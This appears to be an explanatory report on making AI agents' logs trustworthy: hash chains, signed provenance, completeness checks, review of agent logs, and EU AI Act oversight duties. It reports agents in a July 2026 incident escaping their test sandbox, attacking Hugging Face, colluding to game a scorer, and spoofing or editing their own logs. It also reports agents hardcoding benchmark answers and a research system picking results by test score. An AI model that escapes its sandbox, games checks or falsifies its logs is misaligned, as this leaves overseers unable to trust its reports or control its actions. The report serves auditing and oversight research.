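| Digital signature | Who vouched for this log? | That the signer vouched for something false |
| Trusted timestamp | Did this version exist by this time? | That someone invented it shortly before |
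| Merkle tree | Does this entry belong to the log with this root? | That other entries are false or missing |

Bindschaedler and colleagues published their hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger stored on many computers. They estimated that covering 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They think a blockchain is worth using when the two sides of a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party. Between a company and its chosen auditor, a timestamp service may be simpler and cheaper. A university or a journal could also do without a blockchain by receiving the hash directly.

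Chatbot conversations are harder to chain than agent sessions, because users edit old prompts and regenerate answers, which splits a conversation into branches. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that handles this. Each prompt and its answer form one link, the branches of a conversation form a Merkle tree, and all the conversations in an account form a larger Merkle tree. The user and the provider both sign the root of the larger tree. When a user deletes a conversation, the system puts a deletion marker in its place.

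With such a system, an analyst who altered a prompt in an exported chat could not make the provider's signature match. The analyst could still share only a flattering excerpt, or use another account for a conversation they wanted to hide. Providers would also have to adopt the scheme, which so far exists as a prototype.

### Tying agent sessions to a code commit

A company that lets agents write software may hold thousands of session logs without knowing which of them produced a particular line of code. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose a way to link the logs to the code. In their hypothetical example, a developer called Ada uses a coding agent to limit how quickly customers can send orders to a web service. The work takes three sessions and ends in one commit.

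An agent's harness is the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls. In the first step, capture, software attached to the harness writes a log of each session. The log should contain the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and every tool call with its result. Companies could instead put a proxy between the agent and the model to record what passes through. The format requires the harness's name and version but makes the model's name optional, although a reviewer would often want to know both the harness and the model.

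When Ada commits the code, the software uploads the three logs to a registry that the agent can't reach. It computes a SHA-256 hash of each log and puts the hashes in a signed statement about the commit. The statement also lists an accountable owner, any human reviewers, the tools the agent used, the start and end times, and the result. If anyone later replaces a log in the registry, the new file won't match the hash in the signed statement.

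Before the code goes into use, a gate on the company's delivery system retrieves the statement. The gate checks that an authorised signer produced the statement, that the statement concerns this commit, and that all three logs still match their digests. It then applies the company's rules, such as requiring a named owner. If the statement is missing or fails a check, the gate blocks the release. The company could also have a language model read the logs to judge whether the agent kept to its task and followed written guidelines, and record that verdict in a second signed statement.

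This would make some investigations much faster. An investigator could go straight from a faulty commit to the sessions behind it and the person responsible, or from a compromised tool to every commit it had touched.

A rule that only requires a named reviewer can let code through without a second person looking at it. In the example, Ada is both the owner and the reviewer. A company could easily require two different names, but it still wouldn't know whether the second person had read the code.

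Kainan and Hershman describe the components but report no results from operating them, so their paper doesn't show how often capture fails or how often the gate would stop good code. Both work for JFrog, a software company with a commercial interest in the idea. JFrog's *Evidence Management* describes the company's own product for storing signed records of how software was tested and approved. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge the main weakness, which is that a valid signature doesn't show that every session reached the collector. If Ada had asked a chatbot on her phone for half the code and typed it in, the gate would not have detected the missing session.

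### A record on the user's own computer

JFrog's design suits an organisation with a central registry. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, starts from people who run agents on their own machines, where no company may be keeping a log. Zhang argues that they are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what those agents did, and built a program called PunkGo to provide one. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks them against their permissions and records them in a Merkle tree. It makes five guarantees:

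- Agents can add entries but can't change or remove them.
- Every action that is within an agent's permissions and budget gets an entry.
- The root of the tree always matches the entries.
- PunkGo accepts no action outside the agent's permissions.
- No agent can spend more than its budget, which limits how much it can do.

Zhang supports each guarantee with an outline of a proof and a small test. When Zhang altered a stored entry without going through the program, the entry no longer matched the root. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and the program handled about 400 actions a second, which is fast enough for one person's agents. Producing a proof for one entry took about 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries in the log, but a test with 100,000 entries was impractical because of how the program loads its hashes.

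PunkGo's guarantee of completeness covers only the actions it permits. In one test, agents submitted 20 actions, including five attempts to change protected parts of the system. PunkGo recorded the 15 permitted actions and rejected the other five without an entry. A reviewer would not learn of the rejected attempts from the log, although repeated attempts to get past a restriction may be the most important thing an agent did. Zhang suggests an option to record rejections.

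PunkGo also relies on what the agent reports. The agent runs a command itself, then submits the result and a hash of the output. PunkGo checks that the submission has the right format, but not that the command ran or that the output exists.

PunkGo also does not protect the log from someone with full administrator rights, who could stop the program and rebuild the whole tree. This matters little to a user who wants to know what an agent did, but a great deal to an employer or a court judging the user, because the user of a personal computer is normally its administrator. PunkGo can export its roots so that someone else can hold them, but Zhang has not yet set up an outside service to hold them.

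### What an intact log can leave out

An exchange that was never recorded has no hash to check. Zhao and colleagues (2026) base a simple proof on this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. A company might say that a person approved every e-mail its agent sent. In one possible history, the agent sent two e-mails, both approved. In another, it also sent a third, unapproved e-mail and left it out of its log. The log, signatures and hashes are identical in both histories. A reviewer who has only the log can't tell which one happened, so no sound method of checking it can confirm the company's claim. Lodging the final hash with an outsider doesn't help, because the outsider receives the same hash either way.

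A reliable record of one unapproved e-mail is enough to disprove the claim that every e-mail was approved, but confirming the claim requires some way to rule out any unapproved e-mails.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness could falsify its own chained log. They modified the coding agent aider so that it omitted a model reply from its log in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also looked at 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

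Logs can also have gaps when nobody means to deceive. The researchers ran an unmodified version of another coding agent, SWE-agent. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, the logs omitted replies for this reason or because an argument was rejected, yet every log looked complete.

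Crashes cause gaps too. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks permission to refund $450. The company's control system allows the refund and the agent pays it, but the database crashes before saving the decision. After a restart, the decision is missing from the chain, but the chain still verifies. Shaw tested a system that avoids this by saving each decision before telling the agent. Across 70 runs and 13 kinds of failure, such as crashes and full disks, the log contained every decision the system had returned. When Shaw let the database confirm decisions before they were on disk, crashes destroyed seven decisions over five runs, and every chain still verified. Shaw found the losses only because the test program had kept its own list of the decisions it received.

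Because the system saved each decision before sending it to the agent, it sometimes recorded decisions that arrived too late (4,548 answers) or not at all (287 requests). A reviewer who read the log as a list of the agent's actions would therefore count some that may never have happened.

### Comparing the log with someone else's record

Auditors check whether a company's books are complete by comparing them with records the company didn't write, such as confirmations from its bank. They can check an AI log the same way, against the provider's bill. If the provider billed a city department for 41 calls to its model during a project and the department's log shows 33, eight calls are missing from the log.

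The gap doesn't show that anyone removed entries. The agent may have dropped some replies, as SWE-agent did, the software may have repeated failed calls, or a colleague may have used the same account. To find out, the department could match each billed call to an entry by its identifier and time, then ask the provider for the text of the eight calls left unmatched. It would have to do this quickly. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), OpenAI keeps this text for 30 days by default and keeps none for customers with a zero-retention agreement, so the text of the oldest calls may be gone by the time a monthly bill arrives.

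Equal totals would not show that the log is intact and complete either. If someone removed eight real calls from the log and added eight invented ones, both records would still show 41 calls. Auditors therefore trace outside records into the log to find missing calls, and trace log entries back to outside records to find invented ones.

Dai and colleagues tried this with coding agents. They kept a separate ledger that the harness couldn't write to. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, the programs that ran, and the files that changed. They then made one careful change to each of 66 agent logs from a model they hadn't tested before. Comparing the logs with the ledger, using rules they had fixed in advance, exposed 64 of the changes and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it did find more of SWE-agent's missing replies.

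The ledger could be false if the company running the agent had tampered with it. To check, the researchers obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. They also built a harness that changed a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The record of messages then contained the same false result as the log. But the ledger had separately recorded that the test program ended with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

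Zhao and colleagues give an example closer to ordinary office work. The agent's signed log contains three e-mails with attachments, while the company's mail server shows four. The agent or a person using the same account may have sent the fourth, and the server's record doesn't show which. The researchers recommend that companies name a second record-keeper for every important kind of action and have the mail server record which program sent each message.

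Who should keep the log depends on who is being judged. An employer's copy is good evidence about an employee who can't alter it. It is weaker evidence when a regulator is investigating the employer because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* notes, even an append-only log requires outsiders to trust whoever runs it. Similarly, an AI provider is well placed to hold evidence about its customers, but not when a family sues it over what its chatbot told someone. The organisers of First Proof's second batch avoided this problem because they ran the systems and collected the logs themselves, and were not judging their own work or product.

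An outside service that an agent contacts, such as a bank, can also keep the record. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service sign a receipt for what it receives, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The owner could use these receipts to catch an agent that falsifies its own log. Someone investigating the owner would still need the owner to decrypt them.

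### Privacy, storage and redaction

Hashes and signatures take up little space. Xing and colleagues' scheme adds 0.9 percent to the size of an account with 21 kilobytes of text, and the full version of the Agent Flight Recorder uses 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for a plain log. A second record of the whole exchange takes more space. Dai and colleagues' ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the logs it was used to check, and 2.78 times as much in practice, partly because some agents rewrote their entire log at every step.

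Saving every decision before acting also takes time. In Shaw's test on a laptop, saving accounted for about 45 percent of the server's work on each decision, and one customer could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became too long. If the log is unavailable, a strict system must stop the agent. The product Shaw tested lets the action proceed by default and marks the gap, so a company that wants the stricter rule has to choose it.

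The larger problem is privacy, because a second full record contains another copy of every confidential prompt. Zhao and colleagues advise keeping only the fields needed to settle the question. To match 41 calls with a log, for example, a department needs identifiers and times but not the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so a company can give an auditor the keys to three entries out of a thousand. But someone who obtains the key for a whole batch, for instance through a court order, can read everything in it.

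Even a hash can reveal the data it was computed from if that data has few possible values. A vacancy rate with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values between 0 and 100 percent. Anyone who had its hash could hash all 1,001 values and look for the match, unless the software had added a secret random value before hashing.

Redaction interferes with verification because deleting text changes an entry's hash, whether or not the deletion is honest. If the housing department removed a tenant's name from entry 3 of the agent's log, h_3 to h_5 would stop matching, just as they did when someone changed the vacancy rate. Designers can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain, so that the text can be deleted while the chain stays valid. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling what agents may do that takes this approach. The system clears the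 encrypted contents of old entries, keeps their hashes and the decisions, and adds a new entry to record the redaction. It is less certain whether such a deletion satisfies EU privacy law. Bindschaedler and colleagues say this depends partly on what the remaining data reveal.

After redaction, a reviewer can confirm that an exchange took place and that nobody has rearranged the log, but can't read the exchange itself. An employee who can redact entries could remove the text of an embarrassing conversation and still hand over a log that passes every check. It is safer to give that power to whoever has custody of the log, and the entry recording a redaction should include who ordered it and why.

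## What reviewers find in AI agents' logs

An AI agent's session log contains more than a chat transcript, which has only what the user and the model wrote to each other. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's log into three parts. The inputs are everything the agent received before it started, including the task, the rules and the tools it could use. The execution is a loop in which the model often writes out its reasoning, calls a tool, receives a result or an error message, and continues from there. The outputs are the finished work and, if the run was a test, the grade.

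Kainan and Hershman's proposed format also has an optional field that identifies the session that started the current one. A reviewer needs this field when an agent has handed part of its task to other agents, because the mistake may be in one of their logs.

These logs can be extremely long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that public models succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this person is someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor.

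A test run can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (pieces of words) on a single task, according to Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 5,000 hours to read 100 million tokens. Even if nine-tenths of those tokens were earlier text that the software had sent to the model again, reading the rest would take about 500 hours.

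A reader also has to know what the agent was allowed to do. Opening a file of results may be a sensible first step in one task and cheating in another. The instructions that set these limits may come partly from the user, the agent's software and the model's provider, and Kirgis and colleagues warn that this can make it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

### Flaws that the finished paper hides

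Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from planning the experiments to writing the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle for the systems to study, in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. Because the puzzle was new, it could not have been in the systems' training data.

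In one experiment, researchers secretly made 20 or 30 percent of the answers in the test data wrong, so a program that had learned the true rule would score about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs. In those runs it had used a smaller or invented dataset instead of the one it was given, and its papers did not always disclose such changes. It had not looked at the test answers in advance.

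Another experiment examined how the systems choose which result to report. Researchers normally choose a method using training and validation data and save the test data for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist v2 five candidate experiments, one of which was best on all three kinds of data, and it chose that one 82 percent of the time. When they reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores unchanged, it chose the same candidate only 31.5 percent of the time. In 49 percent of trials it chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores, which now had the best test score and which it had never chosen before the reversal. A reader of the final paper would see one good result and could not tell how the system had picked it.

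The researchers then tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch four such flaws as a reviewer. For each flaw, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Data leakage and misuse of performance measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. To plant a data leak, for example, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the log to match.

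| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | Sound projects wrongly flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing performance measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

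The reviewer did about as well as chance when given only the paper. Adding the logs and code improved detection of every flaw, but the reviewer received both together, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the logs. Detection of data leakage improved the most, and a reviewer can often find a leak by reading the code.

The false alarms would be a bigger problem for a journal than they look in the table. If 100 of 1,000 submitted papers had a flaw, then at the study's overall rates the reviewer would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound papers. Only about 22 percent of the flagged papers would have a flaw. An editor would have to check each flagged paper before acting, though newer models may make fewer mistakes.

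Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require both logs and code with AI-generated research, which is more than most journals ask of authors who use AI. The recommendation is sound for systems that log automatically. It would be less effective at catching a person who plants a flaw and edits the log to hide it, because the flaws planted in this study left matching evidence in the log.

### Shortcuts and faulty tests

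Companies often choose agents by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined agents' logs as well as their scores. They ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models on nine benchmarks, and published the logs. They then searched some of the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find behaviour a researcher has described.

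On a benchmark of web research tasks, reviewers found eight cases in which an agent had come across the correct answer in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible answers directly into their code to pass the tests. A score alone wouldn't distinguish these runs from runs in which the agent did the task as intended.

A failing score can also hide important differences in what agents did. Some agents used the wrong credit card to book a flight. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a customer's card details. The difference would matter a great deal to a company responsible for the agent.

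In the logs, the researchers also found a mistake in their own tests. One agent program, which came with a customer service benchmark called TAU-bench, included real test questions in its worked examples. They discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they dropped the results.

In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reexamined the airline section of TAU-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated customer while following the airline's policy. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an official answer that was inconsistent with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

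The researchers measured how often an agent succeeded at a task five times out of five. This is a demanding standard, since an agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each try would meet it only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). The average for 13 models was 20.8 percent on all 50 tasks and 40.0 percent on the 25 sound ones. If the two halves count equally, the average on the flawed tasks was

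2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6 percent

so the agents had almost no chance of consistently passing half of the benchmark. Some increase was likely because the researchers began their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they also checked each task by hand, and a task whose official answer breaks its own rules is faulty however the agents scored.

They then looked at 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for instance by granting an improper refund.

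Even a complete log of what an agent did may not explain the agent's score. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four scoring errors, all found from public files without running any agents. Three were in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose maintainers reproduced them and added disclosures within five weeks. The paper warns that a leaderboard may list a February result beside a July one even though different versions of the grading code produced them. On a related benchmark, a documented correction to the grading moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. The log therefore needs to include the grader's version, instructions and decision.

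Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere, where a shortcut it used may not exist. This is their reply to the objection that reading logs is unnecessary because results are what matter, so an agent that finds a clever shortcut deserves its score. Shortcuts matter in ordinary work too. If the housing analyst asked an agent to calculate this year's vacancy rate from survey data, the agent might copy last year's figure from a press release. The memo would be correct if the rate hadn't changed, and only the log would show that the agent had calculated nothing.

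### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Some of the agents left their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as the first known unauthorised attack by a group of AI agents.

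OpenAI also invited an outside review. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board the agents had used. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

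Reviewers established from the records that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents had started with tasks that an unintended fault in the benchmark made impossible to complete as instructed. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

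The reviewers concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. An outsider who saw only the attack might reasonably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers to the benchmark. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

The agents had also worked out how to produce the answers the scorer required, but they assumed that it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. Although OpenAI had not set up such a check, this false assumption gave the agents a reason to tamper with their own logs.

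At least 96 of the transcripts, or more than 7 percent, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the log showed one command while the agent had run another. In one transcript, a command that should have returned "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". All the examples the reviewers found were small, obvious tests like this one. The true number is probably higher because the automated search missed some cases, including spoofing by the agent that had started the message board. More careful spoofing might be undetectable from the log, and a signature on the log would not expose the false entry.

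Agents also tried to change existing log entries. In a short summary of the full review, Greenblatt (2026) reports that they altered some logs they could access, but the transcripts came from a different source, and the reviewers saw no successful edits to it. The reviewers' findings cover only the period up to 13 July, and OpenAI reports that agents gained wider access to its own systems after that.

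The transcripts also had ordinary gaps. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resets had wiped recent entries, and none gave times for individual actions. The reviewers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. Auditors use the same method when they trace an outside record into a log, and it was possible here only because the board existed separately from the transcripts.

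OpenAI influenced what the reviewers could see and publish. It set the dates, supplied the data, and could remove non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely followed ones METR had published earlier, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour. OpenAI limited the reviewers to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although they had wanted to use more than 100. They could not run the internal model themselves. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the reviewers' work, and the reviewers did not check its claims, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence where they agree.

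Records also do little to prevent harm if nobody recognises what they mean. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI's staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI took one compromised system offline on 5 July, after an outage, but resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. It has since searched the records of millions of runs for similar behaviour.

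### Whether written reasoning explains an action

The reviewers' account of why the agents attacked depends heavily on what the models wrote before acting. This text, often called a chain of thought, may leave out causes of a model's answer, even when it reads like a confession. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers put a hint in the prompt, and models frequently based their answers on it without ever mentioning it in their reasoning. Other work found that models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer.

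A more direct test is to delete one step of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applied this test to 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary for the answer. In o4-mini, a model trained specifically to reason, 74 to 88 percent of the steps were necessary on five of six kinds of task, but only 24 percent were necessary on medical questions.

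The other 82 percent of steps weren't necessarily false. A model may be able to solve an easy problem without writing anything down, and these tasks were short, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the task requires it. That is some reason to trust the reasoning behind a long, difficult attack more than the reasoning behind a one-word answer.

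A model's reasoning can also make disobeying an instruction look justified. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models that were supposed to stay faithful to a source document, using documents it classes as opposing. In 65.1 percent of Claude Sonnet's reasoning chains, the model argued for overriding the source, for example by calling it misinformation, and then departed from it. When GPT-4o failed, it usually discussed the document's structure and never mentioned that it was departing from the content. DeepSeek-V3, the most faithful of the three, stayed with the source in 81.3 percent of cases.

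A reviewer who read only Claude's reasoning might think it was being responsible. The reviewer would also need the original instruction to see that Claude had replaced the task with a different one. GPT-4o's reasoning would contain no sign of a problem, so the reviewer would have to compare the output with the source. Some of these models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Models do not yet seem very good at controlling their reasoning on request. In April 2026, METR reported that four reasoning models followed instructions about how to write their reasoning only 2.9 percent of the time on average. After a small amount of extra training on other tasks, the figure rose to 8.8 percent. That is still low, but the increase shows that training can make reasoning easier to control, and perhaps easier to fake.

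In the July incident, the agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning while looking for ways to disguise their actions. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The reviewers don't know why the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning. They suggest that the models may not have learned to clean up that text because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. If so, this kind of evidence could become less reliable once developers reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning.

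### How often automated readers are wrong

The reviewers could not read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and the reviewers say they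 could not rule out that it misled them. They gave no overall error rate for its work.

Mohl and colleagues measured error rates on a different task. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 check agents' logs for four kinds of fault in a benchmark, then compared the results with human graders' judgments. Because real faults were uncommon, the graders read a sample weighted towards logs that the models had flagged, and the researchers corrected the figures for this weighting.

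| Fault in the benchmark | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Sonnet 4.6 | Found by either | Sound logs flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent could get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| Required answer format was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| Answer was easy to guess | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| A tool or the environment was broken | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Using both models caught more faults but raised more false alarms. The figures are also imprecise. With so few real cases, the 78 percent for broken tools could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 100 percent.

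Many false alarms came from missing context. On one benchmark, the models reported missing software as a fault, although installing it was part of the task. They also flagged nearly every log from a cybersecurity benchmark in which agents are supposed to look for hidden information. But the models also found real problems that human readers might have missed. In one task, the agent was supposed to run three programs and read the labels off the resulting graph, but it found the labels in the code and never ran the programs.

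The human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that people can miss faults in long logs. Their graders could also see the models' findings for the final set of logs, which may have increased agreement between the graders and the models.

A reader's error rate determines how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of logs and a reader catches a share *s* of the faults. If the logs are independent, the chance of finding nothing in *n* logs is

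(1 − *ps*)^*n*

If a fault appears in 5 percent of logs, a person who catches 80 percent of cases and reads 75 logs has less than a 5 percent chance of finding none. A model that catches half the cases needs to read about 120 logs to bring the chance that low. Mohl and colleagues recommend these two sample sizes. Sonnet caught 17 percent of broken-tool cases, and a model with that detection rate would need about 350 logs.

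Measuring *s* takes much more work. Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 confirmed faults for a usable estimate, and if one log in ten has a fault, people would have to read about 1,000 logs to find that many. Checking only the logs that a model has flagged, as Kapoor and colleagues did with a sample of Docent's findings, takes much less work. That shows how many of the flags are right, but not how many faults the model missed.

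Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to decide why they are reading the logs before choosing how to check the results. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, can tolerate false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss, but should worry about misses. Someone estimating how common a behaviour is has to measure both kinds of error. An employer who might discipline the person in charge of an agent should have someone read the flagged passage and the agent's instructions before treating the flag as evidence.

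## Whether agent logs prove human oversight

An employer who disciplines the person in charge of an agent assumes that this person could have stopped it. Suppose a session log shows that an agent asked to delete a folder at 15:02:10 and that someone clicked "allow" one second later. This entry is an approval record, which shows that a person allowed or refused an action the agent proposed. It is good evidence that the request and the click happened, but poor evidence that the person knew what the folder contained, had time to look, or could have refused without getting into trouble with a manager.

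### Logging and oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets out duties for event logging and human oversight in separate articles, and both apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component in a product covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift. An agent that writes code or drafts memos isn't high-risk merely because it works on its own.

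Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 12* says the log should help identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after its sale, and monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list particular events or require the name of anyone who checked an output. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database, must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

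Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as the appliedAI Institute explains in its record-keeping guidance. A deployer therefore couldn't rely on the 30-day copies that OpenAI and Anthropic keep as standard.

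The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

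According to the Austrian regulator RTR, providers must build the tools for oversight and deployers must find the people to carry it out. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* quotes the rule that these people must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

A company could meet the EU AI Act's logging requirements and still fail on human oversight. Suppose an agent screens job applications, and its log contains every application, score and rejection from the past six months. If nobody at the company has the authority to reverse a rejection, oversight is inadequate even though the log is complete. Another company might employ careful recruiters who overturn bad rejections every week but be unable to prove it, because Article 12 doesn't require the log to name them.

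Oversight is also harder for a regulator to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can check that a stop button works by pressing it, but must also test the operator to find out whether they would press it at the right moment.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

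None of these four articles applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation did not change the articles' wording.

A system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A private company that installs a hiring system in November 2027 and doesn't change its design might therefore never have to comply with Article 12 or 14 for that system. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same.

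The law firm Steptoe points out that other parts of the Act were not postponed, including its bans on certain practices, its rules for general-purpose models, and transparency duties that generally apply from August 2026. None of these requires a deployer to keep an agent's log or appoint someone to oversee the agent. The nearest duty already in force concerns AI literacy, and the European Union has weakened it. Employers once had to ensure that staff who operate AI had sufficient AI literacy, but now they need only take measures to help staff develop it.

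### Standards for agent logs

Article 12 leaves companies to work out which events are "relevant", and technical standards should eventually help them. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The 2026 regulation cites the slow preparation of standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It also tells the Commission to request further standards without undue delay and to issue guidelines that cover Articles 12, 14 and 26. An international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025.

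Kainan and Hershman wrote in October 2026 that no widely adopted standard yet covered the origin and governance of agents' work. They discuss a draft specification called TRACE, which links the model's identity, the policy in force and a hash of the tool calls. TRACE describes one execution of an agent but doesn't connect that execution to the resulting code.

One format for signed evidence requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the names of human reviewers optional. It has no dedicated field for what a reviewer saw on the screen or how long the review took. A statement in this format could pass every signature and hash check even if its only information about oversight were an e-mail address.

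### How often people approve

By default, Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97 percent.

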